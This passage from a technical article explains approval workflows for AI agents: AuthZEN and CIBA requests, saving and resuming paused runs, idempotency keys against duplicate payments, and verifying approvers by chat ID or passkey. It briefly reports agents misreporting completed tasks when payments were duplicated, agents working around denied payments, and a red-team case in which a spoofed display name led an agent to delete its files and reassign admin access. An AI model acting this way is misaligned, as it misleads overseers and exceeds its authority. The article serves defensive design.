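  "denial": {"evaluation_id": "eval_81",
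             "expires_at": "12:15",
             "binding_token": "eyJhbGci…"}
}
```

The subject, action and resource are the same as in the original question. The employee remains the subject and the agent is listed separately as the actor, so the manager does not replace the employee as the subject by giving approval. The service must verify the agent's identity before relying on it, and if several agents passed the task along, it must verify every link in that chain.

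The idempotency key is an identifier the sender chooses so that it can retry safely. If the connection drops after the service receives the request but before its reply arrives, the enforcement point sends the same request with the same key, and the service should return the existing task instead of prompting the manager again. If the key is the same but the content has changed, the service must reject the request. A retry also repeats the binding token, so the service has to look up the key before it treats a repeated token as a replay attack. The service should remember the key for at least 24 hours after the task ends.

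The key prevents duplicate approval requests but not duplicate payments, which need their own protection at the bank.

An approval service may also ask for information that was not in the original question, such as a business justification, and can publish a machine-readable form for it. McGuinness forbids the enforcement point from inventing the answers. It must get any missing information from someone who has it or abandon the request. This rule is particularly relevant to agents because a language model can easily write a plausible reason for any payment.

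### Waiting with a task handle

The service accepts the request and returns a task handle:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "arq_93",
    "status": "pending",
    "status_endpoint": "…/requests/arq_93",
    "expires_at": "18:00"
  }
}
```

The manager now has until 18:00. The handle does not depend on the access token that the agent held at 12:05, so it still works after that token expires at 13:00. A restarted process can also use the handle to read the status, but only if it also proves that it is entitled to act on this task. McGuinness leaves saving and restoring the run state to the agent's own software.

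As in CIBA, the enforcement point can poll or wait for a message. If it polls, it should start with intervals of several seconds and lengthen them to at most a minute, which comes to roughly 250 requests over the manager's four-hour delay. To send a message, the service calls an address that the enforcement point supplied. The service must check that the address is permitted, so that nobody can use the service to reach internal systems, and the enforcement point must reject unauthenticated calls. If the call contains only a notice that the status has changed, the enforcement point fetches the result itself.

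A task has one of seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| pending | The request awaits processing or approval | The manager has not answered yet |
| approved | The approval process ended with a yes | The manager agrees at 16:10 |
| denied | The approval process ended with a no | The manager refuses |
| expired | Time ran out before the task finished | Nobody answers by 18:00 |
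| cancelled | Someone withdrew the request | The company withdraws it after the corrected invoice arrives |
| failed | An error prevented completion | The approval system breaks down |
| partial | Items in a bundled request ended differently | The manager approves one of two invoices |

Every task starts as pending and changes once, to one of the final statuses, so a late approval cannot reopen an expired task. Products may add their own statuses, and an enforcement point that does not recognize one must treat the task as not approved. It should also block the action when it cannot get the status.

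### Why an approved task permits nothing yet

At 16:10 the manager agrees, and the enforcement point receives this result:

```
{
  "task": {"id": "arq_93", "status": "approved"},
  "result": {
    "mode": "reevaluate",
    "approval": {"id": "apr_55",
                 "approved_at": "16:10",
                 "approved_until": "16:40"}
  }
}
```

The payment still may not run. The enforcement point has to put its original question to the policy decision point again, this time with the approval attached:

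```
{
  "subject": …, "action": …, "resource": …,
  "context": {
    "approval": {"id": "apr_55",
                 "approved_at": "16:10",
                 "approved_until": "16:40"}
  }
}
```

The payment proceeds only if the decision point returns "decision: true". McGuinness's reason for the extra step is that approvals can take minutes or days, and circumstances may change in the meantime. The employee may have left the company, or a new rule may forbid payments to this supplier. The decision point therefore considers the manager's approval alongside other facts and applies the current policy. It must also verify the approval, either in shared records or through a signed proof sent with it, so a stolen approval number is of little use for a different payment.

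If the decision point refuses, it should give a reason and indicate what to do next:

- "approval_expired" means that the time limit has passed or someone has revoked the approval, and the enforcement point can make a new request.
- "out_of_scope" means that the approval is valid but does not cover this action. A payment of 5,200 euros would get this answer, and it too needs a new request.
- "grant_pending" means that another system has not yet put the approval into effect, so the enforcement point should try again later.
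- "policy_denied" means that current policy forbids the action despite the approval.
- "approval_unverifiable" means that the decision point could not confirm the approval.

In the last two cases, the suggested next step is to do nothing.

In the invoice example, if the agent overlooks the supplier's correction and asks again about 4,800 euros, the request matches the approval exactly and will probably pass the fresh check. The check catches outdated facts only if the policy decision point receives the current ones, for instance through a connection to the invoice system.

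An approval can also cover more than one action. By default, it applies to the original subject, action and resource, and any protected context, until it expires. Two identical payments between 16:10 and 16:40 would both match it unless the company's own systems mark the approval as used.

The approval service may also grant much broader access than the agent requested. In one of McGuinness's examples, an agent asks to use a single search tool for customer records. Its owner approves two and a half hours later, and the agent can then use the whole class of customer-record tools for seven days. McGuinness expects standing grants like this to cut requests by orders of magnitude, and argues that human reviewers would otherwise be overwhelmed. That is probably true, but a week's access to a class of tools is close to the broad advance consent that made an approval queue necessary.

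The result contains no access token either, so the agent's software must still replace its expired token before it can pay. An authorization server can act as the enforcement point and issue a token after the fresh check, as long as the token expires no later than the approval. A separate IETF draft, *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), describes how an authorization server can consult a policy decision point before it issues a token. It leaves token exchange to companion documents.

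### Comparing the two protocols

| | CIBA | AuthZEN profile |
|---|---|---|
| What is approved | Access within a scope, plus payment details if the server supports them | The refused action, or a wider class if the approval service grants it |
| Who may answer | The user whom the client identifies | Any approver the service considers eligible, including an automated one |
| What comes back | An access token and an ID token | A reference to the approval |
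| Who has the final say | The service that receives the token | The policy decision point, in a fresh check |

CIBA suits a company whose bank already accepts tokens with payment details and whose approver is also the account's user. The AuthZEN profile is a better fit for the invoice, where an employee's agent needs a manager's decision under company policy. It distinguishes between the employee, the agent and the approver, and it requires the service to check that the approver is eligible, including whether she is approving her own request. Its disadvantage is that it is newer than CIBA, which has been a final specification since 2021.

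A company that insists on human review also has to configure the AuthZEN approval service to require it. McGuinness allows a person, a fixed rule, a risk score or a model approver to decide, alone or in combination. The service can even approve a request in its first reply. The status is "approved" in every case, so the enforcement point cannot determine from the status alone whether a person read the request.

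### No common inbox

The AuthZEN profile standardizes how software requests approval, but not how approvers find pending requests. McGuinness leaves this out on purpose and accepts that each product will do it differently. A task can include a review link for the approver, but an application has no standard way to list all the requests waiting for one approver.

This is a minor problem for the team that runs the agents. The team can switch approval products and keep most of its enforcement code, because the requests, task handles and statuses stay the same. It would still have to check how the new product interprets broader approvals, since the draft has no general language for describing what an approval covers.

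The manager has more to lose. If the purchasing agent, the personnel system and the cloud platform use different approval products, she may have three inboxes with different layouts. A developer who wants to combine them in one phone app has to write a connector for each. Any limit on her workload also applies only within one product. If each product used Kodathala and colleagues' cap of three pending requests per user, nine requests could be waiting for her at once, and no single queue would show the total.

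CIBA could fill part of this gap. An approval service could use it to send the manager a prompt through the company's authorization server and keep the resulting ID token as evidence that she authenticated. If all three products did this, she could get their prompts in the same sign-in app, while each agent would still receive only a task handle and an approval to check. The products' developers would have to agree on this, because the AuthZEN draft does not require a particular way to contact approvers.

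## Pausing a task and resuming it with its context

With a task handle, the purchasing agent's software can detect at 16:10 that the manager has approved the payment. But the handle doesn't contain any of the agent's work. To continue, the software also needs a record of what the agent was doing at 12:05 and which call it was about to make.

### What the agent needs after the wait

The run state is the information that the software saves so that the agent can continue later. For the invoice, it includes:

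- the conversation, including the employee's instructions;
- the plan and the agent's progress through it;
- the results of earlier tool calls, such as the purchase order and the supplier's account details;
- the pending call with its exact arguments;
- the money the agent has spent so far;
- a reference to the agent's credentials, which themselves stay in a separate store.

Much of the context needed to resume a task is already in the conversation history, because the host sends that history to the model at every step. In *Breaking the Chain*, a talk on resumable agents, Benson (2025) explains that the history is nearly sufficient but doesn't identify which operation to resume at. His prototype stores that operation separately, along with the approver's decision.

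Resuming a task is more complicated when one agent has called another. In Benson's example, a personnel agent calls an account agent, which needs approval before it can grant privileges. If the software restored only the account agent, there would be no caller to receive its result. The personnel agent's saved object therefore contains another object of the same form for the account agent, and this nesting can continue to any depth.

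The spending total needs different treatment because it can change during the wait. If the agent had spent 600 euros by 12:05 and a parallel task spent another 1,000 in the afternoon, restoring the saved total would leave out the 1,000 euros. The policy system should keep the real total, and the run state needs only a copy for the model to plan with.

Without a saved run state, the simplest way to block a call is to return an error. The model then treats "permission denied" as the result of the payment and may give up on the invoice or look for another way to pay it. When the manager approves four hours later, there is no paused task to resume. Someone could restart the agent with the original instructions, but it would have to repeat its research and might propose a different payment, which her approval would not cover. OpenAI therefore tells developers to resume a paused run from its saved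 state instead of starting with a new user message.

A connection timeout leaves even more uncertainty than an explicit refusal, which shows that the payment did not run. If the connection to the bank drops, the agent's software can't tell whether the bank received the request, and the payment may still go through later.

### Keeping the process open

The simplest way to preserve the context is to leave the program running until the manager answers. The run state stays in memory, so the developer doesn't have to save or reload anything. Benson reports that this approach was common among the frameworks his team examined.

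It works well for a developer who approves commands at a terminal. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a similar short pause, typically minutes long, in which an MCP server asks for input while it handles a request. For the invoice, the process would have to keep running for four hours and five minutes. If an administrator restarted the machine at 15:00, the conversation and the pending payment would be lost. If a sub-agent had proposed the payment, every agent above it would also have to keep running.

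### Saving the run state and reloading it

The software can instead save the run state to a database, shut the agent down and load the state again after the decision. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents this for its Agents SDK, a library for building agents:

1. The model proposes the payment, and the SDK finds that the payment tool requires approval.
2. The run stops and returns a list of pending calls to the application.
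3. The application converts the result into a "RunState" object and saves it as text.
4. After the manager decides, the application loads the object and marks the call as approved or rejected.
5. The application runs the agent again from that state, and the agent continues where it stopped.

If the manager has approved only one of two pending invoices, the agent can pay it and pause again with the other still open. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, also ends the run at the pause and starts a new one with the responses.

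LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as a graph of steps called nodes, has a less obvious way of resuming. A function called "interrupt" stops the current node, and LangGraph saves the state under a thread ID. The application must use the same ID to resume, because a new ID starts with an empty state. According to LangChain, the node then runs again from its beginning, and this time "interrupt" returns the manager's answer. Any code before the interrupt therefore runs twice:

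```
def pay_invoice(state):
    email_supplier("We are processing your invoice.")
    answer = interrupt("Pay 4,800 euros?")
    if answer == "yes":
        bank.pay(state.invoice)
```

The supplier gets one email at 12:05 and another at 16:10. LangChain recommends moving operations such as sending email after the interrupt or into a separate node. In the forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains about having to split nodes in two to prevent this repetition.

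When parallel branches pause together in LangGraph, the application can match each answer to its question by ID. But if one node asks several questions in sequence, LangGraph matches the answers by position. If the node skips a question on its second run, it could apply the answer about one payment to a different payment.

The state survives a restart only if it is in durable storage. Agno, another agent framework, requires a database for paused runs, according to its *Human-in-the-Loop*. LangGraph also offers an in-memory store, which *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) recommends only for local tests. The same paper suggests an ordinary queue when the approval happens outside the application and no graph state has to resume. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a design for running agents in companies, requires the software to rebuild a task from its saved checkpoint alone.

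Developers may change the agent while a task is paused for several days. For example, if a developer changes the payment tool to expect cents instead of euros, a saved call with the amount 4800 would pay 48 euros. OpenAI recommends saving a version marker with the run state so that the application can load the state with matching code.

The saved state also needs protection from tampering. In his demonstration, Benson approves the pending call by editing a field in the saved file. This is convenient for showing the mechanism, but in a company it would let anyone with write access to the file approve a payment. The application should get the decision from the approval service.

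### Sleeping until an event arrives

A durable workflow is a program whose platform records the result of each completed step. The program can stop for a long time, and when it restarts, the platform uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps.

On Cloudflare's platform, the "waitForApproval" function pauses the workflow, and the wait can last for months without keeping an agent running. In the company's expense example, the approval times out after seven days. Another example schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24. With those settings, the manager in the invoice example would get a reminder at 16:05, five minutes before she answers.

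Vercel's *Building human-in-the-loop agents for community moderation with durable workflows* applies the idea to forum posts. The agent decides clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to moderators in Slack. Each button in the Slack message contains a token that identifies the waiting workflow. The workflow resumes when a moderator clicks a button. If nobody clicks within 48 hours, it resumes with "dismiss". A payment workflow needs a timeout that does not transfer the money.

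This design takes some planning because the developer has to mark each outside operation as a step. It also offers limited protection against a crash in the middle of a step. If the bank has made the payment but the platform crashes before recording the result, a retry can repeat the payment.

### Continuing with other work

An agent processing 20 invoices doesn't need to stop at the first one that requires approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a design in which a call that needs approval returns a "pending_approval_id" and an estimated wait. The system saves the tool name, parameters and risk assessment, and the agent can work on other tasks or tell the employee about the delay. After the decision, the system resumes the call and notifies the agent, which can use the result in its next round of planning.

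This saves time but allows new mistakes. The model might treat the pending identifier as proof of payment and tell the supplier that the money is on its way. It might also pay the invoice by another method during the wait, and the approved payment would then pay it a second time. The software should therefore block any step that depends on the payment and cancel the held action if the agent changes its plan.

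Non-blocking calls still need durable storage, because the agent may restart while an approval is pending.

| Design | Restart during the wait | Wait of several days | Several pending actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open process | Loses the task | Must keep running | A crash loses them all |
| Saved run state | Reloads from a durable store | Works if the code can still read the saved state | The application matches each answer to a call |
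| Durable workflow | Continues from recorded steps | Can sleep for months on Cloudflare | Each action needs its own event or workflow |
| Non-blocking call | Depends on how the system stores the call and the agent's state | The agent can do other work | Each action has its own pending identifier |

A saved run state or a durable workflow would be enough for the single invoice. The non-blocking design is more useful when the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

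### Resuming the invoice payment at 16:10

When the manager's approval arrives, the access token has been expired for more than three hours. The agent's software could resume the payment like this:

```
def resume(task_id):
    held = store.claim(task_id)
    if held is None:
        return                     # another process has it

    decision = approvals.read(task_id)
    if decision.status != "approved":
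        return tell_agent(decision)

    token = credentials.renew(held.credential_ref)
    invoice = invoices.read(held.invoice_id, token)
    if invoice.amount != held.amount:
        return tell_agent("Not paid: the invoice changed.")
    if not policy.allows(held.call, decision):
        return tell_agent("Not paid: policy refused it.")

    result = bank.pay(held.call, token, key=held.key)
    store.save_result(task_id, result)
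    return tell_agent(result)
```

The software first matches the decision to the saved call and claims the task so no other process can resume it at the same time. It needs the original identifier to make the match. In Workato's *Resume a task*, for instance, a reply with the existing task ID continues the original task instead of starting a new one.

When approvals take place in an outside system, LangChain recommends that the resume signal mean only that someone has returned to the task. The software should then look up the actual decision and, if the approval is still pending, pause again without submitting another request.

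The backend next renews the credential, using the refresh token that the saved reference identifies in the credential store. It makes sense to do this at 16:10 instead of every hour during the wait, because a paused agent doesn't need a live token. The refresh token should not be in the run state. OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of saved context and notes that replacing the context on loading doesn't remove the old context from the copy already saved.

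Renewal may fail, for example because the company has revoked the employee's access. The manager's approval cannot replace that access. If the sign-in has only expired, the employee can sign in again. But the approval lasts only until 16:40, so if the employee signs in at 17:00, the agent will also need a new approval.

With a valid token, the software can read the invoice again and repeat the policy check. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. In the example, the software finds the supplier's corrected invoice and doesn't pay. It must also give the agent the new invoice, because the old one is still in the conversation and the model might otherwise keep using it to plan.

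### How a restart can pay an invoice twice

Suppose instead that the supplier never corrected the invoice. The checks succeed, and the software sends the payment:

1. The bank transfers 4,800 euros.
2. The agent's process crashes before it saves the bank's reply.
3. A new process loads the run state and finds an approved payment without a result.
4. The new process sends the payment again, and the bank transfers another 4,800 euros.

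The company has now paid 9,600 euros on one approval. To prevent this, the payment needs an idempotency key separate from the one on the approval request, and the bank has to support it. The software creates the key when it first holds the payment, saves it with the pending call and sends it with every attempt, so at step 4 the bank returns the result of the first transfer. If the software generated a new key for the retry, the bank would treat it as a separate payment.

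The bank also has to store the key until the retry arrives. Pan and Hou's system keeps keys for 24 hours by default. If a crash on Friday delayed the retry until Monday, a bank with the same limit could pay the invoice again.

Checking the bank's records before a retry is less reliable. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) explains why with two cases that the agent can't tell apart, because the bank's records show no payment in either. In one, the bank never received the payment request. In the other, the request is still in progress and will complete after a delay δ. Suppose the agent always retries within a time T, because otherwise the invoice might never be paid, and completed payments take a time λ to appear in the records. If δ > T + λ, the agent sends the second payment before the first appears in the records, and both go through.

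Waiting longer solves the problem only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. With a key, the agent can retry immediately, because both requests carry the same key and the bank executes only one.

Li measured how often agents duplicate writes in 25,930 runs with simulated services, nine models and several kinds of failure. When the service had completed a write but its reply was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated 0.5% of writes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Offering an idempotency key on every write reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The study tested timeouts and similar faults, not approval pauses, but a crash after an approved payment creates the same uncertainty about whether the action went through.

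In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A company therefore has to compare the bank's records with the approvals instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### Why the software should create the key

Models may fail to reuse a key after an error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated applications. If a program fails halfway, some of its changes have already taken effect when the agent rewrites it and continues. The paper estimates that 24.6% of the partial failures it could confirm led to a harmful recovery, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 repeated an earlier effect, and the others deleted data or made a wrong new change. Nearly all the confirmed failures involved a shopping application, so the rate may not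 apply to payments.

They then asked one model to label its own operations. Across 17 replayed failures, harmful recoveries fell only from six to five when the software enforced the labels, because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers. This seems to conflict with Li's result, but Li also found that the remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Li tested stronger models on simpler calls, and the 17 cases came from a small pilot with one local model.

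Software could also derive the key from the contents of the call. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched necessary writes in 30 episodes, such as putting a product back in the cart after clearing it. If a company's key left out the invoice number, payments for two deliveries at the same price could look like the same payment.

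An approval queue makes it easier to choose an idempotency key. Each held action already has a record, so the software can create one key for that record and reuse it when retrying after a crash. If a standing grant covers several payments, each payment needs its own key. These keys can't prevent a wrong first payment, so the checks before execution still matter.

### Tests of resumed runs

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks, mostly with scripted workflows instead of live models. A separate ledger counted each external effect, so the tests could detect duplicates that the frameworks' saved state did not show.

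In all three frameworks that could save a run while it waited for approval, the pending request survived when Khan killed the process, and the approved action later ran once. Recovery was less reliable when a crash interrupted other work. LangGraph repeated a completed task even though it had saved the task's result. CrewAI repeated completed work after restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation, and the run's final state looked correct because the framework had rebuilt it from the beginning.

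When two processes resumed the same LangGraph approval at once, the approved action ran twice in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. LangGraph did not record the approval as used until the approved step had finished, so each process found it unused. A slow payment therefore leaves more time for another process to repeat it.

This could happen if the manager clicks twice or if the approval service repeats a notification. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before running anything. In the repeated test, one process continued and the other received an error. Vercel's guide also describes an error on a second click, but it doesn't test simultaneous clicks.

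Khan also ran 240 tests with live models. In 80 of them, an agent used LangGraph to pause before a tool call and continue after approval. None of these 80 runs repeated the action. The results are from a preprint by one independent researcher who also built the repair, and the code was not yet public.

There is less evidence about whether an agent still does good work after a long wait. Khan counted effects and compared saved states, while Li and Trofimov and Novikov studied recovery from failures. Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks but did not test resumption after approval. Their results therefore don't show that an agent works well after a wait under their non-blocking design, and the descriptions by Agno, Cloudflare and Vercel don't show this for their own systems either.

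### What to tell the agent when the payment does not run

The manager might refuse the payment, ask for a change or never answer. If the agent gets the same error in every case, it has no basis for choosing what to do next. A useful reply states whether the action ran, why it stopped and what the agent can do about it:

```
{
  "status": "denied",
  "executed": false,
  "reason": "The goods have not arrived.",
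  "next_step": "Ask the warehouse for a delivery date."
}
```

Several designs support part of this. Pan and Hou's design returns the approver's reason with a refusal, and Cloudflare's rejection function accepts a reason. Strands Agents, another agent framework, lets the developer cancel a call with a default or custom message. A custom message is usually worth the effort because a default one can't include the specific reason, such as the goods being late.

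| Outcome | What the agent should learn | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The payment did not run, and why the manager refused | Resolve the problem or report it to the employee |
| Expired | The payment did not run, and nobody decided | Ask the employee whether it is still needed |
| Change requested | The payment did not run, and what must change | Prepare a new request |
| Result unknown | The bank may have paid | Wait while the software checks or retries with the same key |

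Pan and Hou's 50-task trial offers some indirect support for detailed replies. With their interface, which suggests corrections and next actions, the agent recovered from 8 of 11 errors, compared with 2 of 16 under the conventional interface. The trial changed several features at once and did not test an approver's refusals separately, so it can't show how much a written reason helps.

An approval request may expire because the manager was away. If the agent treats her silence as a refusal, it could abandon a necessary payment, while retrying immediately would send her the same prompt again. Cloudflare lets the developer choose whether to escalate the request or end the task. If an invoice is due tomorrow, escalating to another authorized manager makes more sense than waiting for the same one again.

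The model may repeat a refused call even when the refusal message is clear. The enforcement point should recognize an identical call and return the existing refusal without prompting the approver again. It also needs a way to accept a genuine revision, such as the same invoice with proof of delivery attached.

When an outside system controls approval, LangChain recommends submitting a revision as a new job instead of changing the old request as the task resumes. Khan's tests also support this. When a saved LangGraph approval received a second, different answer, the framework reused the first answer in all 80 live runs. So if the manager changes her mind, reopening the old checkpoint could repeat the decision she wanted to replace.

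## Notifying the approver and confirming who answered

A saved run can wait for hours, but the invoice stays unpaid until someone with the right authority hears about it. The approval service has to choose an approver, notify her, and confirm that the answer at 16:10 came from her. This last step takes the most care, because a colleague or a piece of software could send the same "yes" as the manager.

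### Choosing an approver

The service should look up approvers in the company's own records, such as its staff directory and spending limits. If it accepted a name from the agent, a compromised agent could choose who decides. If the manager may approve payments of up to 5,000 euros, she can decide on the original invoice, but the new request for the supplier's corrected amount of 5,200 euros has to go to someone with a higher limit, such as the finance director.

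A company will usually also want to stop people from approving their own payments. To do this, the service has to compare the approver with the person who started the task, however many agents have handled it since. Comparing only the names on the request and the answer would miss a case where "purchasing-agent" makes the request and "employee-42", the employee it is working for, approves it.

Self-approval makes sense when a user wants a say over her own agent. Permit, which sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, supports both self-approval and administrator approval, according to its guide *Require human approval for agent tool calls*. Administrators can hold calls to a tool until one of them approves, and a user can require her own approval before her agent changes or deletes anything. If both rules apply to a call, the gateway prompts only the administrators, which avoids a second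 prompt but leaves out the user.

The company should name a substitute for an absent approver in advance, with a start date, an end date and a spending limit. The substitute should sign in with her own account, because the record will name the wrong person if she uses the manager's login. The service also has to check that the substitute is eligible to approve the request. If she is the employee who wanted the payment, the request must go to someone else. In Vuppala's anecdote, the assistant tried to change a permission itself while a dashboard's owner was away, and a named substitute would at least have given it someone to ask.

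When an agent serves several people, for example in a team's chat channel, the service needs to get the requester's identity for each task from the signed-in account that started it. Permit's approval card names both the agent and the person it is acting for. Permit's exemption for trusted agents is riskier, because by default it covers everyone in the organization who connects under the agent's ID, including people the administrator did not have in mind. Permit warns about this and offers a narrower setting that exempts only chosen pairs of person and agent.

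Eligibility can also change while a request is waiting. The manager might move to another department at 15:00, so the service should check her authority again when she answers. Permit's gateway cancels a waiting request if someone blocks the agent or revokes the user's approval of it.

### Email, chat, dashboard or phone

*Building an AI Agent that puts humans in the loop* (Bell, 2025) describes a demo for a card-issuing company that connects an agent to Knock, a messaging service that can reach an administrator by email, text message, push notification or Slack. The administrator approves a new card by clicking a link in the message. *Clear every pending approval without leaving Slack* (Esoofally, 2026) describes a faster arrangement for busy reviewers, in which Agno's Slack interface shows several pending approvals together and the reviewer can resolve them all in the channel.

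Permit uses email and Slack only to announce a request. The message to administrators names the tool and the server and links to the dashboard, which shows the exact arguments. When a user approves her own agent's changes, the email names only the server. This keeps payment details out of inboxes and chat channels, but the approver has to take another step to see them.

Phone products put more emphasis on confirming the approver's identity. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes HYPR's AgentPass, which sends sensitive operations to a human supervisor, who authorizes them with a passkey, a cryptographic login usually kept on a phone or security key.

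| Channel | Speed | Detail shown | Evidence of who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email link that approves when opened | One click | Whatever fits in the email | Only that someone or something had the link |
| Email link to a signed-in page | One click, a decision and perhaps a sign-in | The full request | The approver's company account |
| Chat button | One click in a program she already has open | Usually a summary | Her chat account, if the service checks it |
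| Dashboard | Slow unless she has it open, then quick for many requests | The full request | Her dashboard account |
| Phone prompt with a passkey | Seconds, if the phone is at hand | Limited by the screen | The passkey registered to her |

The speeds are estimates based on the number of steps, because these product descriptions give no response times. A company can measure its own response times, and Permit's history page lists the decision time for each request.

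The company can use one channel for the notice and another for the decision. For the 4,800 euro invoice, it could reasonably send the manager a chat message that links to a signed-in page, where she confirms with her passkey. This takes perhaps half a minute longer than a chat button, which hardly matters after a four-hour wait, but the extra steps would matter more for 40 small requests a day. Permit's dashboard has an "Approve All" button for such loads, but a single click on 20 requests is weak evidence that anyone read them all.

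Someone also has to set up the notification channels. If a Permit customer enters no email recipients and no Slack address, nobody outside the dashboard is notified of a request, and it may time out.

### What a review link may do

In Bell's demo, the program that handles the approval link checks only that the URL contains a message ID, then records the approval. Bell later adds a check that stops a second click from issuing a second card, but it doesn't establish who made the first click.

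Security software can also open links in email. Safe Links, a Microsoft security service, scans web addresses during email delivery and again when someone clicks. The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links* describes a related problem with approval links in the company's software. When the recipient clicks, a scanner opens the link first and uses up its one-time code, so the recipient sees a warning even though the approval has gone through. If a scanner opened such a link when the email arrived, it could approve a payment before the manager had read the message.

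Adding a confirmation button to the page helps, because most scanners that fetch a page don't press buttons. But Suped, an email services company, points out that some scanners run the page's scripts, which can submit the form automatically. For riskier actions, it suggests having the recipient copy a short code from the email into the page. Descope, which sells login software, has built-in steps that detect scanners. The code shows only that someone could read the email, so a payment approval also needs a proper sign-in.

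A safe review link follows a few rules:

- The address contains a random request identifier and no payment details, personal data or login token.
- The page requires the visitor to sign in and checks that her account may decide on this request.
- Opening the page changes nothing. The approver decides in a separate step on the page.
- The service accepts one decision per request but allows any number of visits, so a scanner can't use the link up.
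- After the deadline, the page shows what happened to the request but accepts no decision.

Sign-in alone would stop an outside scanner, but the manager's own browser may load a preview of the page while she is signed in, so opening the page must not count as approval even for her. The rule against login tokens also appears in *Elicitation* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification on asking users for input. It forbids links that are already signed in to a protected resource, because a malicious client could use one to impersonate the user.

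### Why a chat name is not an identity

Many chat services let users choose their own display names. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study, in which an outsider changed a Discord display name to match the name of an agent's owner. The agent accepted the outsider as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrator access. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email but then tried to verify it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which might itself have been compromised.

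A chat approval should therefore identify the approver by the permanent account identifier that the chat service sends with each click. The approval service verifies that the message came from the chat service, matches the identifier to an employee in the company's directory, and checks that this employee may decide. A colleague who may not decide can still see the button in the channel, but clicking it has no effect. Esoofally's announcement doesn't explain how Agno's interface makes this check, so a company that uses the interface for payments should find out.

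Even when the account matches, the check is only as reliable as the account's protection. If the manager left her chat program open on a shared computer, someone else could answer from her account. The company might accept that risk for a 40 euro order and require a passkey for the invoice.

### Could the agent have produced the answer?

Kodathala and colleagues propose a test for whether an approval adds anything to the agent's own authority. An approval counts as a separate factor only if an attacker who compromises the agent still cannot produce it. Such an attacker controls the agent's machine and every channel the agent can read or write.

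A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails this test because other software or people in the channel can send it. A one-time code that the manager types into the chat also fails, because the agent receives the code and can attach it to a different payment. An email link that grants authority fails if the agent can read the mailbox, as many office agents can.

Fallback methods need the same scrutiny. When a user's sign-in is more than 15 minutes old, Permit's default settings require her to sign in again or enter a code sent by email before she can decide on a request. An agent that can read her email can use the code itself. Permit reduces this problem by requiring users who have a passkey to confirm each decision with it.

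Whether a method passes the test depends on where it is kept as well as on its type. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey on the agent's machine doesn't provide independence. Their preferred design keeps the passkey on the user's phone, and the gateway sends the approval page to the phone without going through the agent.

However, their experiments did not show that the phone helps. They compared it with a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's machine. The two performed identically in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and the three differences came from standing grants that only the phone version offered. The experiments never compromised the machine's display, where a second device should matter most. The argument for the phone therefore depends on the assumed attacker and on the signed evidence the phone provides.

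An independent approval can still be mistaken. If the manager approves a forged invoice on her own phone, her approval meets the test, but the money is still lost.

### How a passkey confirms the approver

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. An authenticator, such as a phone or security key, holds the private key, and the approval service holds the public key. When the manager decides, the service sends a fresh random value called a challenge. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, the authenticator signs the challenge, and the service checks the signature with the public key.

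This way, she has no password or code to type into the wrong page. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, also ties each passkey to the website that registered it, so a lookalike site can't get a signature the real site would accept.

Registration needs protection too, because any person or program that registered the first passkey for the manager's account could approve in her name. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a one-time token, delivered by a separate route, for the first registration. Some passkeys also sync between a person's devices, which could put a copy on the laptop where the agent runs. A company can avoid this by issuing security keys with a passkey that stays on the key, as an employer does in one of W3C's examples.

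A successful passkey check doesn't prove everything that a label such as "human-approved" suggests. W3C distinguishes user presence, usually tested by a touch, from user verification, which involves a PIN, a password or a biometric check. Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* adds two claims that need their own evidence.

| Fact | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the device | A user presence test | Who touched it |
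| A known user unlocked it | A PIN or fingerprint check | Which person, if several can unlock the same device |
| A living person was there | A liveness check on the camera image or other sample | Whether it was the right person, and what she agreed to |
| She meant to approve this action | A deliberate confirmation of the displayed details | Whether she understood them or was under pressure |

W3C acknowledges that a "verified" user may not always be the same person, because a family or a team may share a device and its PIN. The result alone also doesn't show the website whether the user entered a PIN or used a fingerprint.

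A phone's front camera can recognize its owner while she is reading the news, so recognizing her face doesn't show that she intends to log in. According to Gervais, this is why NIST requires an explicit step, such as tapping a button, when a system logs people in by face. That tap shows only an intention to log in. To approve a payment, the manager has to confirm the payee and amount, and her confirmation has to apply to that payment alone. The authenticator doesn't display the payment, so she depends on the page to show it correctly.

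Asking people to compare codes doesn't reliably establish intent either. According to NIST's *Change Log*, its current authentication guidelines disallow logins in which a user compares secrets from two channels. Gervais explains that people may approve without comparing the secrets. CIBA's binding message relies on the same sort of comparison, so it is better as a reminder of which request is open than as proof that the manager checked it.

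### Asking through the agent's own client

MCP has a built-in way for a server to ask the user something during a tool call, which it calls elicitation. A database server, for example, could ask for confirmation before it runs a query that deletes data. Under the version of 28 July 2026, the exchange works as follows:

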